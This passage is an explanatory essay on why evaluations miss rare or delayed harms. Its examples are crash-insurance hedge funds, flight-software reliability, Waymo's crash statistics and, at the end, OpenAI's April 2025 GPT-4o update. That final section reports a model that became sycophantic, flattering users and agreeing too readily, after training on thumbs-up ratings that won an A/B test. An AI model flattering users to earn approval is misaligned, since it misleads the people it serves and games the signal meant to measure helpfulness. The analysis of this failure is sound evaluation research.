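| Shortcuts | 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Hot topics | 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Hot topics | 9 | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
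| Hot topics | 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The framework reduced bias by 39% to 82% across all six cases, but had a higher squared error in five of them. Its average forecast was closer to the truth, but any single forecast could be further off because errors in one week's prediction carry over into the next. It also captured the direction of both trends, which the early average cannot do. For a company deciding whether to extend a test, the direction may matter more than the exact size of the effect. For the hot-topics feature, though, even the earliest of these forecasts used eight weeks of data, far more than a typical A/B test collects.

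## Investment funds that sell protection against crashes

Investors often choose a fund by its returns over the past few years. A fund can build an excellent record by selling *put options*, which work like insurance against a fall in the market. The buyer pays the fund a premium, and if the market is below an agreed level (the strike price) on a certain date, the fund pays the buyer the difference. When the strike price is well below the current market, the fund usually keeps the whole premium, but a crash can cost it many times what it collected in premiums.

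*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) uses market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 to simulate Capital Decimation Partners, a fund that only sold protection against crashes. The fund started with $10 million. Each month it could sell puts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with strike prices about 7% below the index's current level and at most three months until expiry.

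In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold puts on 230,000 units of the index at a strike price of 360 and collected a premium of about $1.06 million. The index stood at 411 when the puts expired in March, so the fund kept the whole premium. If the index had instead fallen 19%, to about 312, these puts alone would have cost the fund the premium and its entire $10 million.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
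|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Sharpe ratio (yearly) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of returns. Investors use it to check whether a fund earned its returns just by taking more risk. The fund's ratio was twice the index's. At the fund's yearly returns, $1 would have grown to about $27, compared with $3.70 in the index.

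An investor who reviewed the fund at the end of 1997 would have seen two losing months out of 72. The fund lost 2.8% in the worse one, compared with 5.3% in the index's worst month. Then, in August and September 1998, the fund lost nearly a third of its value. The simulated fund recovers within two months, but Lo thinks a real one would probably have closed before then, so even the eight-year record makes the strategy look better than it was.

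Selling insurance against crashes can be a legitimate business. Lo compares it to catastrophe reinsurance, in which companies knowingly accept rare, large losses and set aside reserves for them. But investors who don't know a fund is selling this insurance may mistake its premium income for evidence of skill.

### Five clean years

Suppose a strategy has a 10% chance of ruin each year, independent of earlier years. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.9^5, or 59%, and its chance of surviving ten years is 35%. The chance of survival takes 29 years to fall below 5%.

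Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe a manager called Oz who runs such a strategy with $100 million. Oz sells 111 options, each of which pays $1 million if an event with a 10% probability happens within the year. Oz then invests the $11 million from the sales and the original $100 million in government bills yielding 4%. In nine years out of ten, the options expire worthless and the fund gains 15.5%. If the event happens, the fund pays out $111 million and has only the interest left.

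Oz charges a typical hedge fund fee of 2% of assets plus 20% of any return above 4%. After fees, investors would have about $100.3 million on average at the end of the first year, compared with $104 million if they had bought the bills themselves. Oz can expect to earn over $19 million in five years.

Measuring a small crash risk directly from past returns is nearly impossible. Lo calculates that estimating a 5% yearly probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data. Observing more funds doesn't help much if they all sell insurance against the same crash, because they will all do well until it comes. The harm is rare rather than late, since a crash can cause losses within weeks of a fund selling the options. But because the funds share a single cause of failure, adding years would expose the harm and adding funds would not, so the rough check for late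 and rare harms would wrongly suggest that it is late.

More frequent reports don't help either. Foster and Young show that a manager who must report daily is as likely to keep a clean record over a given number of years as one who reports yearly.

### How to imitate skill

Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can imitate any record of returns that never falls below a benchmark, such as government bills. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies the fund by x each year, relative to the benchmark. To copy this for one year, an imitator with a fund of size w does the following:

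1. Sell c options, each of which pays 1 with probability 1 − 1/x, at their fair price of 1 − 1/x.
2. Choose c so that the fund can pay if the event happens: w + c(1 − 1/x) = c, which gives c = xw.
3. With probability 1/x, the options expire worthless and the fund holds xw, exactly what the skilled manager would have. Otherwise it loses everything.

The average result is (1/x) × xw = w, so the imitator has added nothing. Over several years, the chance of a perfect imitation is 1 divided by the total multiple. For example, an imitator has a 1/1.03^10, or 74%, chance of beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years.

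| Return above the benchmark each year | Chance of a clean record after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

In *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, Noe and Young (2012) consider a manager who beats the market by 8% a year and whom an investor initially thinks is equally likely to be skilled or imitating skill. The investor would need to see about 38 such years, without a bad one, to become 95% sure that the manager is skilled. Five years would raise the probability of skill only from 50% to about 60%. This assumes that a skilled manager never has a bad year, so the investor's real task would be harder.

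The construction also assumes that the imitator can sell the options at a fair price. Trading costs would make imitation harder, but buyers who pay extra for protection would make it easier.

### Bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

One common proposal is to pay bonuses only after several years. Noe and Young consider a trader who earns 20% of any gain over the market and takes a 5% yearly risk of wiping out the fund to beat the market by 5%. With yearly bonuses, the trader gets about 1% of the fund's original value for each year without a crash. With a single bonus after five years, the trader has a 77% chance of collecting 5.6%, which is more than five yearly bonuses because the gains compound. On these simplified figures, the trader earns an average of about 4.3% of the original fund either way, so deferral delays the bonus but barely changes its average size.

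A clawback requires a manager to repay past bonuses after a loss. A five-year clawback works much like a five-year deferral, and a manager whose fund crashes in year six can keep the earliest bonuses. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that neither deferral nor clawbacks will eliminate this kind of gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

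Making managers invest their own money in the fund doesn't solve the problem either. The imitator's bets are fair, so on average they don't reduce the value of the manager's own stake, and the manager still earns fees from other investors. The manager may also be able to offset the risk to that stake with opposite bets elsewhere.

Penalizing managers for a crash does not separate skilled managers from imitators. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million for ten years and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 3% a year could have earned an extra $3.44 million by investing that money, so will demand a larger fee. An imitator offered exactly $3.44 million has a 74.4% chance of collecting it and a 25.6% chance of losing the deposit, so the expected gain and expected loss are both $2.56 million. Both managers will therefore accept any higher fee and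 refuse any lower one. The same is true of a deposit of any size.

This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that imitators care only about average winnings, but many people would refuse an even bet with $10 million of their own money. It also assumes that skilled managers could earn the same high returns on their deposits elsewhere. If they couldn't, they would accept a lower fee, and a penalty could keep imitators out without discouraging skilled managers. Noe and Young say that only severe personal penalties are effective.

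Makarov and Plantin are more optimistic about contracts in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (2015). In their model, managers sometimes give up profitable strategies and take on hidden crash risk because it makes them look more skilled, especially if they are impatient. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts that deter this by adjusting when managers are paid. Such a contract may stop skilled managers from gambling even if investors still cannot tell from returns alone who has skill.

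Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, found that over 22 years hedge funds kept about 50% of investors' total gains as incentive fees, although the average contract specified about 20%. Managers collected fees on gains and did not return them after losses, and some funds closed while below their previous peak. Ordinary bad luck can produce the same pattern, so it isn't evidence that the managers were hiding crash risk.

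### Seeing what a fund holds

Foster and Young's result applies to investors who see only returns. An investor who saw Capital Decimation Partners' list of puts would understand the strategy immediately. But Lo describes a second fund that takes a similar risk without selling options. It trades 500 stocks, buying more of each stock as its price falls and selling as the price rises. In one stock, the fund's holding jumped from 5,850 shares to 33,013 in a week when the price fell from $40.25 to $36.50.

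These trades reproduce the results of having sold a put on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25, though they look like bargain hunting. If the stock kept falling, the fund would keep buying and could end up with millions of shares in a collapsing company. A list of today's holdings would not reveal this risk. Investors would need to know the trading rule, or calculate what the fund would do and lose in a severe fall.

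Such calculations can reveal a danger long before it appears in the returns. LJM, a Chicago firm, sold options on S&P 500 futures for clients that included a mutual fund with about $800 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2021) alleges that the firm told investors to expect a worst-case daily loss of about 20% in that fund, and that its chief risk officer had reached this figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounding up.

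LJM also ran a stress test every trading day to calculate how much its current positions would lose if the market moved as it had in past crises, such as 2008. According to the SEC, on nearly every day from late 2016 to early 2018, the tests showed possible losses larger than LJM had disclosed. Many showed losses near or above 100%. In February 2018, LJM's funds lost about 80% of their value, more than $1 billion, in two trading days. The stress tests gave a much better warning than the fund's record and did not require more years of returns, but they could help only if someone acted on them.

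An inspection also has to examine a fund's real positions. Allianz Global Investors' US business ran the Structured Alpha funds, which traded options for pension funds and other institutions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged*, the managers had promised investors particular hedges against a sudden crash. In late 2015, as those hedges became more expensive, the managers secretly began buying cheaper ones that gave much less protection. Nobody in the firm's risk or compliance departments checked whether the hedges matched the managers' promises. The funds collapsed in March 2020.

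### Shifting costs beyond the window

Rofecoxib's effect on the heart did not depend on how long Merck planned to run its trials, but a fund manager can choose a strategy after learning how long investors will wait before judging it. The manager may then deliberately choose one whose losses will probably come after the evaluation window.

Waiting longer, the usual remedy, works less well here because Oz can take less crash risk each year to avoid becoming more likely to be exposed. Under Foster and Young's formula, Oz can beat the benchmark by 11% a year for five years with a 59% chance of a clean record. If investors wait ten years instead, Oz can keep the same 59% chance by cutting the yearly crash risk from 10% to about 5%. This roughly halves the outperformance it can fake, to 5.4% a year.

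Investors can end up with the same dangerous funds without any deliberate shifting. If some managers sell crash protection because they think it is a good investment, their funds will tend to have the best records after several calm years. Foster and Young distinguish a con artist, who knows that the returns are fake, from an unskilled manager who believes in them, and point out that both are bad for investors. They also cite Agarwal and Naik's finding that many stock-focused hedge funds had returns resembling those from selling puts. Foster and Young note that this doesn't prove the managers were doing it consciously.

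Returns alone are therefore unlikely to distinguish deliberate shifting from selection. Following the same manager through a change in the evaluation window or pay date would provide better evidence. If selection explains everything, each manager's strategy should stay the same, and only the mix of surviving funds should change. A manager who takes different risks after investors announce a longer window is responding to the evaluation, though not necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

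Managers' knowledge and their statements to investors are evidence of intent. The SEC's complaint quotes an email in which LJM's owner called the straight answers to investors' questions about worst-case losses "ugly" and added, "Hell I would run." It also alleges that the firm took more risk in late 2017 and early 2018 to reach its target returns, while assuring investors that its risk was consistent. If so, the firm changed its own behavior, which selection among firms would not explain. The defendants agreed to pay about $6 million in total and settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC (2025).

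The evidence against Allianz's managers is stronger. In one risk report for investors, they changed a projected crash loss of 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting a digit, according to the SEC (2022). Allianz's US business admitted defrauding investors. The investors had put about $11 billion into the strategy, paid over $550 million in fees and lost more than $5 billion. Years after the crash, courts imposed penalties much harsher than a lost bonus. They ordered the three managers to forfeit about $33 million in total and sentenced one to 18 months of home confinement, the SEC (2025) reports.

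Both cases came to light because the funds crashed. A manager who took the same risks and closed the fund in a calm year would probably have kept the fees and attracted no investigation, so court cases cannot show how common deliberate shifting is.

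## Flight software and driverless cars

A fund that sells protection against crashes might collapse once in ten or twenty years, while engineers who build flight-control computers aim for about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why civil aviation needs such a low rate. Over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

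The US regulator's figure formally excludes software faults. The industry's guidelines for flight software set no failure rate, because their drafters found no method that could estimate one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including software.

Software doesn't wear out. A fault is there from the first flight and causes a failure when a particular combination of inputs occurs. If neither the software nor its use changes, the hazard rate is roughly constant, so the harm is rare but about as likely early in service as late.

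### Three billion hours without a failure

Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, by the rule of three. One computer would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 computers running side by side would need 342 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. That implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

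Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system is usually idle. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is almost no idle time to skip.

Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but point out that other doubts then matter more. The simulator may be wrong, and so may the program that checks each answer.

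How much should a clean test reassure someone who knows little else about the software? Suppose the failure rate is a constant λ, and treat every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. After T failure-free hours, the probability density of λ is T × e^(−λT). The chance of a further t hours without a failure is then

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a system that has run for T hours without failing has only even odds of running for another T hours without failing. Even odds of surviving the next billion hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of completing a 10-hour flight without a failure is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, so about one flight in a hundred would fail.

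Someone could reasonably choose a different starting belief, but feasible tests are several orders of magnitude shorter than the target. Littlewood and Strigini show that an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run a million more without failure must essentially have believed it could do so before testing began.

### Finding and fixing faults

As engineers fix faults, *reliability growth models* use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the software has become. The engineer James Duane noticed in the 1960s that cumulative failures often follow a power law. Larry Crow, working at a US Army agency called AMSAA, later turned this into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. The expected number of failures by time t is

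N(t) = a × t^b

The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, a × b × t^(b−1), and the current mean time between failures is 1 divided by that rate. If b is 1, the software isn't improving. If b is below 1, failures become less frequent as testing continues.

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the number of failures by time t is √t. The failure rate is then 1/(2√t), and the mean time between failures is 2√t.

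| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Current mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 hours |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,000 hours |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 20,000 hours |

Each tenfold increase in the time between failures takes a hundred times as much testing. Reaching a billion hours between failures would take 2.5 × 10^17 hours of testing, about 2,000 times the age of the universe.

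Littlewood and Strigini use a different growth model to analyze data from a real command and control system, and the results come close to this pattern. By the 40th failure, testers had run the software for 6,380 seconds and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, the running time was 11.7 times as long, but the estimated mean time to failure had risen only 3.6-fold, to 1,054 seconds.

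Returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Engineers remove them early, and each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. Edward Adams found an extreme case in IBM's records of faults in nine large software products. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces his data, which group faults by the average time each would take to cause a failure. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the slowest group, at 60,000 months (5,000 years), and at most about 1% were in the fastest, at 19 months.

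These figures imply that a few faults cause most failures. In the first product, the two groups of faults with the shortest times to failure contain 1.9% of the faults but would produce about two-thirds of the failures, while the 5,000-year faults would produce under 1%. Fixing one 5,000-year fault therefore makes almost no difference to a typical user. But across 10,000 machines, each of these faults should cause a failure about twice a year, which is a lot if the failure can kill someone.

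Butler and Finelli extrapolated a growth model to aviation's requirements. They used an earlier experiment in which removing bugs from a small program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

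A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Growth models usually assume that fixes work, or average over the occasional bad one, so a failed repair may not affect their estimates until it causes a failure. For safety-critical software, Littlewood conservatively advises treating the program after each fix as a new program and counting only the failure-free running since then.

### Evidence from outside the test

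Most arguments for trusting flight software with less testing rely on evidence other than its test record. One such argument is that its developers have a good history. If a team's methods have produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about those methods, Littlewood and Strigini estimate a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next system will also be reliable enough. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system will miss its target. The calculation assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, though nobody knows how to measure that similarity for software, and that someone has confirmed the earlier systems were reliable enough.

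Software can be extremely reliable before anyone can prove it, and past experience provides some evidence of reliability. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent airliners had borne out the claims their makers made beforehand, though equally competent engineers built the software of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of two versions failing together in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their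 failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Voting still improved reliability in experiments, but measuring the improvement in a particular system would require the same impossibly long test.

A simple backup may offer more. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code, backed up by a much simpler hard-wired one. Suppose the complex system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no design faults at all. Littlewood assumes, pessimistically, that a faulty backup would fail every time the main system did. The chance that both fail is then

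1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

Reaching 95% confidence by testing the combination directly would take three million failure-free demands. The shortcut assumes that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup contains a fault. That is more plausible than assuming two complex programs fail independently, but it is still an assumption, and someone also has to justify the 99% figure.

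Formal proof could supply part of that justification, since a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including those that would take 5,000 years to arrive. This holds only if the proof is correct and the specification describes what the aircraft or reactor needs. If the specification omits a dangerous situation, the program can satisfy it and still cause an accident. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

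Engineers can also require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow a safety case to assume that software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers toward separate backup systems. Showing even that level of reliability with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. Testers ran a campaign of that size for Sizewell B, but the tests did not fully represent real demands. According to Littlewood, experts concluded that the evidence as a whole supported a claim of only 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which proved sufficient when they re-examined the plant's wider safety case.

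### RAND's 275 million miles

Cars crash much more often than airliners fail catastrophically, so showing that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver is easier, though still slow. The research organization RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they match the 2013 US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the rule of three gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

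A fleet that is safe but not perfect will eventually have a fatal crash, and demonstrating its safety then takes more miles of driving. RAND estimates that if driverless cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 5 billion miles.

These calculations ignore everything known about the car before it reached the road. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) include this prior knowledge by using *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. The conservative version needs only a limited statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in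 the car's safety once the road-test data are included.

With no deaths, the least favorable beliefs put 90% on a rate of exactly a hundredth of the human rate, ε, and 10% on a rate just above the human one, p. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Clean miles favor the lower rate, so after n of them the odds are 9 × e^((p − ε)n). Setting this equal to 19 gives

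n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. But if the engineers begin only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and they need 476 million miles, so the answer depends heavily on whether the 90% was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that brings the car to a safe stop. The system would be independent of the car's machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. The method also requires more miles than RAND's when people die. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under RAND's approach.

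Both calculations treat miles as independent, but a car that makes one mistake in heavy rain may make several more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about independence. They find that if assessors start with too little confidence in the system, a long enough run of failure-free tests can make them less confident. A perfect record may be evidence that the tests were much alike, in which case each adds little information.

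### Waymo's crash record by severity

Waymo's taxis in several US cities had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences it published.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
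|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

All three reductions are statistically significant. They are also close to the 82%, 83% and 92% that Waymo reported for the period through December 2025, after about 170 million miles.

Human crash data are less complete than Waymo's, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human data toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for time of day. It relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report, so the count of three could rise.

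An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute, which US insurers fund, judged which of the companies' reported crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because the law does not require companies to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily.

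Exposure is much lower for individual cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, meaning it had none there. The table applies the rule of three to each city.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 84% |
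| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 158% |

The record in Los Angeles is strong evidence of a large improvement. In Atlanta, an average human driver would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash, so the absence of serious crashes there is weak evidence. Differences in more common outcomes become statistically significant sooner. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo already had statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments.

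For some types of crash, the comparison with human drivers also remains uncertain even when all cities are combined. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have been in about 13, and chance could explain that difference.

Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, but even if there had been only one death over that distance, the upper bound on the expected number would be 4.7, too high to rule out a rate worse than the human one. If Waymo's true fatality rate is 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give it a good chance of showing that it is safer. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles,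 because smaller differences are harder to detect.

Until then, the case that Waymo prevents deaths rests on injuries as a surrogate. Injuries are a fairly good surrogate, since the reduction is at least as large for serious injuries as for minor ones. But they could miss an unusual failure that rarely injures anyone but is often fatal when it does.

### When the software changes

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include miles driven by earlier versions of its software. Using the total to estimate the current version's safety assumes that updates have not made the software less safe. If a new release had ten times the crash rate of the earlier ones and had driven 1% of the total miles, the cumulative crash rate would rise by only 9%, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

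If testing started again with each release, as Littlewood advises, some claims would be impossible to test. At 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo reported after its 2025 results, driving RAND's 275 million miles on one release would take about 16 months. A company that updates its software more often than that could never finish the test.

Common outcomes, such as injury crashes, can still reveal a bad release. At Waymo's current rate, 4 million miles produce about three injury crashes. If an update installed across the fleet doubled that rate, four weeks of driving would bring about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, and the company would probably notice. But Waymo has only about two serious crashes a year at that mileage. An update that doubled only the serious crashes could remain in use for years before the crash data clearly showed the increase.

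Growth models allow for changes in the software, so they may seem suited to this problem, but test plans based on them depend on an accurate curve describing how reliability grows. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) plan tests both for a constant failure rate and for one that changes as developers update the system. The second case requires such a curve.

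Zhao and colleagues tried several growth models, including Duane's, on 51 months of Waymo's early road tests. They used 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the car. The models' estimates initially differed, but after the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, most estimated that the cars would typically travel 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. These estimates may be useful for planning tests, but they can't establish that the latest version is safe, because the predictions of a model that has been accurate for years won't reflect a bad update until the update causes failures.

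Disengagements can also be the wrong outcome to measure. A human driver who comes to trust the car may stop taking over when necessary, so disengagements can fall while the danger grows. Zhao and colleagues warn that judging companies by this number would encourage them to reduce disengagements instead of crashes.

Earlier miles are still relevant if successive versions share most of their design and the developers test each one carefully. Waymo says it decides before deployment whether a release is safe enough, using a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by test results. The crash record is then a check on that process. Steady results over many releases are evidence that the process works, much like a software team's history of successful projects, but both are weaker evidence if the next release is unusually different.

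### Testing dangerous scenarios on purpose

Developers can also stage dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares this with ordinary driving. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of everyday situations and a fraction d of staged ones. The chance that t tests all miss the fault is (1 − q)^t in ordinary driving and (1 − d)^t in staged tests, so staged tests are more likely to find it whenever d is larger than q.

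If a fault appears in one in a million everyday situations but one in a thousand staged tests, 3,000 staged tests have a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 0.3% for 3,000 everyday situations. Developers can also rerun the whole set of staged tests on each new version of the software before the next update.

But the tests have to include the right situations. Suppose developers divide driving into 100 kinds of situation and test each equally, but the fault lies in a kind that makes up 20% of real driving. That kind gets only 1% of the staged tests, so ordinary driving would find the fault sooner. Developers who search for unusual failures may also find mainly faults like IBM's 5,000-year ones, and fixing those would barely reduce the number of crashes.

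To estimate a crash rate from staged tests, developers have to multiply the failure rate in each kind of situation by how often that situation occurs on the road, then add the results. If a car hits a pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 tests where someone steps out from behind a van, and that happens once every 10,000 miles, this situation contributes one collision per 10 million miles. An error in either figure makes the estimate wrong, and leaving out a situation in which the car could crash makes it too low.

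Simulated driving must also resemble real driving. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With those samples, developers cannot be 95% confident that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. They could improve the simulator and compare again, because near misses are common enough to count. A feasible road sample will usually contain no fatal crashes, so developers cannot check simulated fatal crashes against real ones. They then have to rely on how well the simulator models the physics of the car and the behavior of other road users.

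## The ChatGPT update that won its A/B test

Waymo can count its crashes, but OpenAI has no comparable record of the harm its chatbot does. Users may rate an answer highly even though it harms them. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users preferred the new version in an A/B test. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

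### Training on thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

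Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. Suppose two changes each raise the ratings' share by 8 percentage points. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins, by 0.69 to 0.65. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.66, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would not discover this reversal.

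### The decision to launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions about topics like math and coding, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch checks tracked sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test that compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

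The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the internal decision. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of a version that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

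The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to the A/B test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

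### Why more testing would not have caught the flattery

Testers noticed the flattery before launch and users noticed it within two days, so it was neither late nor rare. OpenAI measured the wrong outcome by using ratings as a surrogate endpoint for helpfulness. It had also used ratings to train the model, so the A/B test was not an independent check. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

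OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But judging by a later experiment, even a three-week test based on ratings would probably have favored the sycophantic version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt better afterward.

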